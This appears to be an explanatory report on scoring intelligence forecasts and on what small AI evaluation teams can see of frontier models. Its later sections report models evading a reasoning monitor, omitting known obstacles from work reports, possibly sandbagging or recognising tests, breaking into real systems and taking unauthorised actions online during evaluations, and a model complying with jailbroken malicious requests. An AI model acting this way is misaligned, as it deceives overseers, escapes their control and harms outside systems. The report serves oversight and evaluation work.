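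The committee had also completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950. Scores cover only forecasts that somebody made, so they would not have revealed these misses or NAB's gap on the far right.

American officials tried to score their National Intelligence Estimates in the 1950s. Abbot Smith, who later ran the office that wrote them, tried to calculate how often the estimates were right and concluded that it was impossible. A 2016 American report found that 87 percent of US intelligence agencies' judgements about the future tested accurate, but it also classed 45 percent of all judgements as unclear.

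ODNI's graders check a sample of American papers every year against its analytic standards, but Riehle writes that they leave out accuracy because it is so hard to determine. Grading the process instead makes sense only if good process leads to good forecasts. In a 2025 article in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, Manger and van der Weide tested whether it does, using reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. Reports that followed the American standards more closely were more often right about whether an event would happen, but following the standards was only weakly linked to the accuracy of the reports' probabilities. The result may not apply to experienced analysts.

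Lehner and colleagues also answered objections from American analysts. One was that a warning can prevent the event it predicts, which makes a good forecast look wrong. They proposed marking the forecasts that may have changed policy and scoring them separately, to find out how often this happens. Another was that excellent analysis sometimes produces a wrong forecast. They agreed that a manager should investigate a single bad miss by rereading the paper, and use scores only to judge large groups of forecasts.

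### From a judgement to a score

A unit can score a judgement if people who know what happened would agree on whether it came true. "Tension on the border will remain high" fails this test. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) shows how much detail a good question may need with an invented example, which defines a "lethal confrontation" between two groups as one that kills at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side, before a stated date.

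The author then records a probability, and once the date has passed, someone outside the team decides whether the event happened. That person should not see the probability, since knowing that a respected colleague said 90 percent may lead them to give the forecast the benefit of the doubt. Even experts can struggle with loose wording. When Lehner and colleagues asked two experts whether outside actors had been a "major driver" of violence in Iraq, one was certain that they had and the other couldn't answer.

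The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Σ means the sum over all forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
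|---|---|---|---|
| The northern army crosses the border within 30 days | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| The general joins a coup by December | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| The central bank runs out of foreign currency this year | 25% | Yes | 0.5625 |
| The president wins next month's election | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| Peace talks begin by 1 June | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.1625** |

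Analysts cannot expect to improve this score by exaggerating or hedging. An analyst who correctly believes that an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a squared error of 0.21 by reporting 70 percent. Saying 60 percent raises the expected error to 0.22, and saying 100 percent raises it to 0.30.

The Brier score mixes the analyst's skill with the difficulty of the questions, so researchers split it into three parts:

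Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

- **Uncertainty** = b × (1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. It is highest when half of them do.
- **Discrimination** = (1/N) × Σ n(h − b)². The sum now runs over each probability level that the analyst used. At each level, n is the number of forecasts and h is the share that came true.
- **Calibration error** = (1/N) × Σ n(p − h)², which is 0 if every level matches what happened.

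In the example, three of the five events happened, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. One of the three events forecast at 25 percent happened, as did both events forecast at 75 percent, so discrimination is about 0.107 and calibration error about 0.029. The Brier score is 0.24 − 0.107 + 0.029, or about 0.162. Discrimination divided by uncertainty is about 0.44, meaning the forecasts explained about 44 percent of the variation in outcomes.

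Another way to measure discrimination is to pair every event that happened with every event that did not. The score is the share of pairs in which the event that happened had the higher forecast probability, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average and perfect discrimination scores 1. In the example, four of the six pairs are ranked correctly and two are tied, so the score is 0.83.

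### The Canadian record

The best evidence on a small assessment unit comes from the Middle East and Africa division that Alan Barnes ran at IAS. He gave its analysts fixed terms for likelihood, each with an assigned number. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal copies but left them out of the copies sent to readers. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist, recalled in the magazine Policy Options that Barnes was already tracking outcomes when they met.

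Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The analysts had given 1,943 of these forecasts a numerical probability, and two outside experts could say clearly whether 1,562 of those had come true. After removing 30 forecasts by teams and 18 with incomplete data, the researchers had 1,514 to score.

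Excluding the few forecasts at 50 percent, 94 percent were on the right side of even odds. The mean Brier score was 0.074. Uncertainty was 0.240, almost the same as in the five-forecast example, discrimination was 0.182 and calibration error was 0.016. The forecasts therefore explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts explained about 20 percent, though they answered different questions under different conditions.

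The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were on average about eight percentage points too close to 50 percent.

| Group of forecasts | Discrimination (share of pairs) | Median underconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 0.951 | No significant difference |
| Junior analysts | 0.909 | No significant difference |
| Easier questions | 0.966 | 4.4 points |
| Harder questions | 0.913 | 10.6 points |
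| Less important questions | No significant difference | 4.4 points |
| More important questions | No significant difference | 7.1 points |

These analysts became more cautious as questions got harder, whereas people usually become more overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest this was because the analysts had to defend their papers to managers and sceptical readers, especially on important subjects. The analysts were not simply playing safe, since they made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent.

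Seven senior analysts wrote 68 percent of the forecasts, and two of them also count as juniors because they gained seniority during the study. Most of the seniors had more than four years in IAS. Their better discrimination gives some support for keeping analysts for a long time, although weak forecasters may have left sooner. The scores describe the division's whole process, because managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often commented.

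### Correcting underconfidence

A unit that knows it is underconfident can move its probabilities away from 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes used this formula:

t = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the original probability, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. If a is 1, t equals p. The best value of a for the Canadian forecasts was 2.2. For a forecast of 75 percent, pᵃ is about 0.531 and (1 − p)ᵃ is about 0.047, so t is 0.531 ÷ 0.578, or about 92 percent. In terms of odds, the formula raises the original odds, 3 to 1, to the power of 2.2, which gives about 11 to 1.

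The correction cut the typical gap between the probabilities and what happened from 12.7 points to 4.2. Because 92 percent was not on the division's scale, the researchers also tried moving each corrected forecast to the nearest value on the scale. This turned 75 percent into 90 and 25 percent into 10, and left a gap of 4.6 points.

This simpler version also turned 90 percent into 100, which would be risky in practice. A minister who hears that something is certain has no reason to prepare for the alternative, so a unit would do better to stop at 95 or 98 percent. The researchers chose 2.2 because it worked best on the same forecasts they then used to measure the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller on new forecasts.

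Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record. Even at IAS, regular readers might already have learned to treat its "likely" as "very likely". If IAS made its forecasts more extreme without telling these readers, they would correct the forecasts a second time.

A much larger study shows that the formula could make judgements less accurate elsewhere. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 judgements. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. The Canadian formula would have raised those 90 percent judgements to 99 percent.

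The officials' mean Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better on average by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Those who spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, almost entirely because they became more cautious. The same warning could have made Barnes's division less accurate.

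Both results can be right. Friedman measured quick survey answers on many subjects, mostly about current facts, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions and had their drafts reviewed. This suggests that specialist knowledge and review may help prevent overconfidence, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered.

### How far to trust the Canadian results

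The 1,514 forecasts were those clear enough to score. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had ambiguous outcomes. When the researchers included these, assigning outcomes values such as 0.25 for "probably didn't happen" and 0.5 for "unknown", the Brier score worsened only to 0.090. That test is rather lenient, because no forecast can be more than 0.5 away from an outcome of 0.5. In a separate check, the researchers assigned a probability of 50 percent to forecasts without numbers, and the score was 0.097.

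As with the Iraq papers, Barnes was judging his own division's work. He decided which analysts were senior and reviewed the ratings of difficulty and importance. Outside experts decided what had happened, which is an important safeguard. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both of them checked. That is good, but the remaining disagreement means that the 94 percent figure is approximate.

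The study also covers only one kind of judgement. A quarter of the division's judgements were explanations and another 15 percent were conditional, such as "if the talks fail, the army will probably attack". A good forecasting score would not show how well IAS judges hidden facts about the present.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could translate the wording of 2,013 into probabilities, and these again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. They could not translate the other 1,609, or 44 percent. Even if each of these had meant a 50 percent chance, the whole set would still have been far better than guesswork.

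The later study also tested whether the analysts scored well because they had chosen easy questions. The key judgements at the front of papers were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts close to certainty, which should have been the easiest, discriminated less well than the others. Both results count against that explanation, but they don't show how another unit would have done on the same questions.

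Mandel and Irwin reviewed this programme and reanalysed its data. They found that accuracy falls substantially when readers supply their own meanings for words such as "likely", and recommended putting numbers in the papers. An earlier report, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), covered 1,422 forecasts, including some from interdepartmental committees. These publications come from one research programme and partly reuse its data, so they are not four independent confirmations.

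None of the Canadian studies compares IAS with a larger agency on the same questions. Stastny and Lehner found a calibration error of 0.097 in American reports, about six times the Canadian figure, but they thought their questions were unusually hard. The Canadian results show that a small team can forecast well, but not whether it forecasts better than a large one or would improve with more people.

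### Analysts against a prediction market

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as the group's probability. American intelligence agencies have run one on a classified network, using points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 highly regarded intelligence reports and posted them on this market. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied.

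The market's probabilities were on average 30 points away from the outcome, and the readers' interpretations of the reports were 42 points away. Participants in the market had seen later news, but this did not seem to explain the difference. The market's lead was smallest on the questions posted longest after the report came out, and it persisted when the readers updated their interpretations to include current events.

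The readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) used these forecasts to challenge the result.

| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Interpretation updated for current events | 0.238 |
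| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers did about as well as the market without help from a crowd. Their final forecasts scored better, though the difference could be due to chance. Mandel also found a strong correlation between what readers believed and what they thought the reports implied. He argued that their own views had probably influenced their interpretations, so the study did not measure the reports' accuracy.

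In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same events will naturally be correlated. For example, if someone predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather website's predictions, both sets will be high in summer and low in winter. They found that readers' interpretations had an average correlation of 0.43 with their own views and 0.26 with other readers' views, which suggested that personal views explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the interpretations. They added that they had meant to score the reports as readers understood them.

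That defence supports a claim about how readers interpret the reports. On more than a quarter of the questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more, so the wording clearly left a lot of room for misunderstanding. The defence gives much weaker support to the claim that markets forecast better than analysts, since five analysts working alone matched this market. Nobody could score the report writers' own probabilities, because the reports didn't contain any.

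The reports still seem to have been useful. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecast away from what they thought the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. These readers had apparently learned from the explanation while rejecting the conclusion. Mandel proposed a fairer trial, in which the market and analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions. A team of ten is too small for a market, but it can average its members' separate estimates.

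### How many forecasts are enough

A perfectly calibrated team that makes 20 forecasts at 75 percent should expect 15 to come true, but luck could easily make the number higher or lower. About 95 percent of the time, the share that comes true will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where p is the forecast probability and n is the number of forecasts.

| Forecasts at 75% | Margin either way | Normal range for a perfectly calibrated team |
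|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 points | 56–94% |
| 50 | 12 points | 63–87% |
| 100 | 8 points | 67–83% |
| 200 | 6 points | 69–81% |

If the team were as underconfident as the Canadian formula implies, about 18 of its 20 forecasts would come true. But a perfectly calibrated team would get 18 or more right about one time in 11, so the team could not be sure that it was underconfident. With 200 forecasts, the underconfident team would get about 184 right and the calibrated one about 150, a difference that luck would almost never produce.

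The real margin of error is often wider, because the calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. If all 20 concern the same war, one surprise could make most of them wrong. A team should therefore count the separate situations its forecasts cover as well as the forecasts.

Barnes's division produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year, but it spread them over nine probability levels. A team can get larger groups by treating a 25 percent chance that the army will attack as a 75 percent chance that it won't. It should also occasionally check forecasts below and above 50 percent separately, because combining them can hide a tendency to believe false statements. Friedman found that officials were especially prone to this. When he asked some of them the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others the reverse, the average answers to such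 pairs totaled 110 percent.

The same study offers a quicker way to collect data. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, mostly about facts that the researchers could check at once. Running the survey for a group and preparing everyone's feedback took about 20 minutes. Ten analysts answering 40 questions each would produce 400 judgements in a morning. These would reflect the analysts' instincts more than the unit's finished papers, but they could show a new analyst that the statements he considers 90 percent likely are true only about 60 percent of the time.

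### A routine for a team of ten

A team of ten could score 240 forecasts a year, or two per analyst each month. The times below are rough guesses.

1. **Choose the forecasts.** Each month the analyst picks one judgement from a finished paper and the manager picks another, so that nobody can select only easy questions. The analyst rewrites each as an event with a deadline. Some papers will contain nothing suitable. Manger and van der Weide had to discard 92 of the 248 Dutch reports because they only described a situation.
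2. **Record them.** The log needs the probability, the deadline, the analyst's experience, and the question's difficulty and importance. The Government of Canada's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020), the public data set behind the 2014 study, has a similar layout that a team could copy. Nobody may change an entry after publication. At five minutes per forecast, choosing and recording take 20 hours a year.
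3. **Have an outsider code the outcomes.** Twice a year, someone from another unit marks each event as "happened", "did not happen" or "unclear" without seeing the probabilities. This takes about 40 hours a year, and a second person needs another seven to check 40 of the answers. Two small units could do this for each other.
4. **Calculate the scores.** A spreadsheet can work out the Brier score, calibration and discrimination in about a day a year. The team should compare its Brier score with what it would have got by always saying 50 percent, and report how many outcomes were unclear.
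5. **Discuss the misses.** The whole team spends an hour twice a year on its worst forecasts and on important events that nobody forecast at all. Including everyone's time, this costs 20 hours.

Scoring takes about 94 hours in total, or 13 working days, which is less than 1 percent of the team's year. After the first year the team will know how many of its judgements are too vague to score, and it can fix that problem immediately. It should wait until it has a few hundred scored forecasts before correcting its probabilities, and then test the correction on the next year's forecasts before using it in papers.

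Managers should not use the scores to rank analysts. Each analyst will make only 24 forecasts a year, so luck would decide much of the order. Detecting the difference between senior and junior analysts took all 1,514 Canadian forecasts, and even then a gap that large would appear about one time in 40 if the two groups were equally good. Analysts who expected a ranking would also have a reason to avoid the hard questions on which ministers most need help.

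## What small AI evaluation teams can and cannot see

An AI evaluation team could keep the same kind of log, but it needs access to a model before it can judge it, and the developer usually decides whether, when and on what terms to grant that access. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, whereas an assessment unit that loses one ally's reports can still use its embassies and the newspapers.

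### The teams and their workload

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, both evaluates general-purpose models and enforces European rules on them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donor-funded Californian non-profit, tests models and reviews developers' claims about safety. Redwood Research, another non-profit, does similar work.

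The British institute has about £66 million a year and the American centre has $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute.

That money has to cover a lot of models. By a conservative count, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released 13 notable models between January and November 2026, some of them only to selected customers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder came out in the same week of October, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #190*. If the British institute spent its whole £66 million testing those 13, it would have about £5 million for each. The American centre, doing the same, would have less than $800,000 for each. The count leaves out Chinese and European developers and any models that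 companies use only internally.

A single review may involve only a few people, which a budget doesn't show. Three people signed METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for a pilot at OpenAI that summer.

Developers can also hire these people away. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reported that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, political science or philosophy. It suggested that access might tempt outside experts even more than money, because they cannot see the most advanced work from outside.

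METR's most thorough recent assessment examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to a German version of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. At about 11 weeks per model, assessing 13 models one after another would take about 143 weeks.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing each company at intervals instead of each model on release. Assessing four companies for 11 weeks each would take 44 weeks, so a single team could just fit all four into a year. But a company can start using a new model the week after the evaluators leave.

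### Where the information comes from

| Source | Who controls it | What may be missing | May the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | The developer | Secret passages; problems the developer hasn't noticed | Yes, on the public version |
| Direct testing | The developer before release; any customer afterwards | Models for internal use only; behaviour that changes during tests | Depends on the agreement before release; usually yes afterwards |
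| Internal records and staff | The developer | Anything outside the agreed scope | Often subject to redaction or a veto |
| Incident reports | The developer, the evaluator or the victim | Incidents that nobody noticed or logged | Yes, once they are public |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once they are online | Training records; unreleased models; the company's own safeguards | Yes |
| Intelligence on foreign developers | The collectors | Sources and context | Rarely |

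A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. Some cards are frank about a model's faults. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed in its November 2026 card that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, at least in some tests, at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. The model was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

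David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. But in the passages that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson discusses the companies' culture and does not say that the reports were false.

A developer can also leave something out because it doesn't know about it. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting at Anthropic disabled logging and the filters against helping with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there, according to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

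Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came out during those 11 months and did not treat the platforms as a risk. An evaluator could have read every secret passage in it and still missed the problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations, found no clear malicious use and disclosed the failure in August. It added that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist.

The August report also contains a review by Anthropic's own model Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents. The review described the report as mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this one could check the report against documents that most outsiders never see.

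### The limits of testing

Evaluators can check some claims by testing the model themselves, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe. A model could even "sandbag", or perform worse on purpose, for example to avoid closer monitoring, so a low score on a dangerous task might not mean that the model can't do it.

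Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. But companies also use models they have not released. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one estimate put AI progress at about 1.7 times its earlier rate, and including Anthropic's newest internal models raised that to about 1.9. A team that tested only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

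Tests can also do harm. In four cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. In August 2026 the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests.

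ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check that a test environment is secure before they start, specify permitted targets in the model's instructions, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works. These precautions are sensible, but a team of ten has to take time away from testing to carry them out.

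### Incidents and intelligence

The four break-ins also show how much an incident report depends on the search used to produce it. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found the fourth incident in a set that the first search had missed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Automated checks screened about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, which found nothing else as severe. METR's involvement therefore improved the public record before METR had analysed anything. But Anthropic still chose what to search, and one of its models did much of the review.

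Victims can also report incidents, and neither the company nor an evaluator can keep those reports private. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Government teams may also be able to ask intelligence agencies about foreign developers, for instance whether a Chinese company has a stronger model than the one it has published. Britain's institute has had close links to intelligence agencies. Its interim director from autumn 2025 was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with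 the agencies. Henry de Zoete has since become director. How much intelligence the institute receives is not public. A team that receives intelligence will have to judge it much as a small assessment unit judges an ally's reports.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on risks from its models as of 15 July. One of its three main parts covers misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

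Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with a chain of claims:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in some contexts might also go unnoticed, but Anthropic expects little harm from it.
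- Safeguards such as monitoring are likely to prevent a catastrophe from most of these causes, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic engaged them before it announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

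Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to comments but changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train the models to behave well. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi used a heading that accurately described METR as questioning the method but affirming that risk was low, though it left out METR's reason for agreeing.

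The reason for the conclusion affects how long it will hold. A coup may be unlikely because the general is loyal, because the president's guards watch him closely, or because he has no troops. METR's view of the models was closest to the last, and an analyst who held that view of a general would reassess him whenever he received new troops. Anthropic's models were improving quickly. When the review came out on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date the report covered, Anthropic had already given some American organisations a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

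METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Anthropic conceded part of this in its own list of limitations, where it wrote that the models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than anyone has measured.

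The examples in the internal version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. That reader could still have reached the right overall conclusion, because METR's agreement did not depend mainly on monitoring. But as models become more capable, a rating of "low" will depend more on whether the monitoring works, so the same examples could matter far more in the next review.

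Outsiders cannot assess those examples themselves, and METR saw only the ones Anthropic chose to include in its internal report. The veto also creates uncertainty, because the public may never hear of a review that a developer blocked, although it is a good sign that Anthropic allowed a critical one.

### What deeper access added

METR had much more information when it reviewed another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research until extreme abilities appear with little warning. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data, including measurements from training and forecasts for future models. METR could also draw on interviews.

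METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the internal records seem to have changed some minds. The two reviews cover different subjects, so it is impossible to say how much of the sharper finding came from better access.

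The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted a large part of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts who have seen the evidence could reasonably disagree. METR said this was far from ideal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

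Earlier reviews had also relied on private material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first, drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, internal papers, written answers and interviews with staff. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a later report.

Outside review can also change what a developer publishes. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and published it alongside the original so that readers could compare them.

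### Testing Chinese models without their makers' help

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation needed no permission to evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because DeepSeek publishes their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The centre's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests.

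It found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

DeepSeek could not veto these findings, cut a paragraph or withdraw the model during testing. Anyone who doubts the figures can download the same weights and repeat the tests. This kind of check is not possible for the redacted evidence on AI research, which only Anthropic and METR can see. An independent check is useful here because the centre was not neutral. It belonged to a department that promotes American technology abroad, and it chose both the tests and the American models for comparison.

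But access to a model's weights lets evaluators study only how it behaves. The centre could not interview DeepSeek's staff, read records of how they used the models internally or find out what the company had built but not released. Its results are also more than a year old and are of little use for judging the Chinese models of late 2026. A METR-style review of DeepSeek's monitoring would have needed the company's cooperation. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of its best models before the centre could test them as it tested DeepSeek's.

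### Governments as gatekeepers

The US government has become the first outside tester of many new models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026).

Developers had reason to doubt how voluntary this was. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. The White House also told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Transformer reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" for a time. Yet thezvi reported in *AI #176 Part 2* that Sriram Krishnan, a departing White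 House adviser, said President Trump would never set up a formal licensing agency.

The White House announced its framework for evaluating models in August but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). In early November it was still refusing to release details, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Keeping the exact test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, but this doesn't justify hiding the list of dangers. Without that list, a small non-profit can't tell which risks the government has covered and which it should assign its own few people to.

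American policy also affects which models Britain's AI Security Institute can test. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, which said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access.

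In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. His announcement did not name them all, so it does not show whether the institute had received everything it wanted. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Canada had experienced the risk of relying on another country in 2003, when Washington cut the reporting on Iraq it gave Canada for several months.

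The EU has more formal power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. If they are right, the EU's powers would be weakest before release, when British and American testers have done much of their work.

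Several American states have passed reporting laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026 and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Both laws depend on the developer noticing the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth break-in. Illinois went further and became the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will start in 2028.

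### How much developers should hold back

Developers have good reasons for some limits on what evaluators can see. Reuters has reported that companies worry that a researcher who learns how they train their best models could take that knowledge to a rival. The worry is realistic, since in October 2026 OpenAI caught an employee planting a listening device, according to thezvi. Details of a weakness in a monitoring system could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model that read them, avoid detection.

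The terms of METR's recent work show how differently companies can handle these concerns.

| Work | What METR saw | What the developer could cut | What METR could say about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, Anthropic | The internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | It reported that there were none |
| AI research assessment, Anthropic | A private risk report, extensive data and interviews | Any non-public information | That cuts had happened, and whether they mattered to its findings |
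| Monitoring pilot, OpenAI | Code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information in a short public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |

The OpenAI pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two researchers used company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the weaknesses they had found but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

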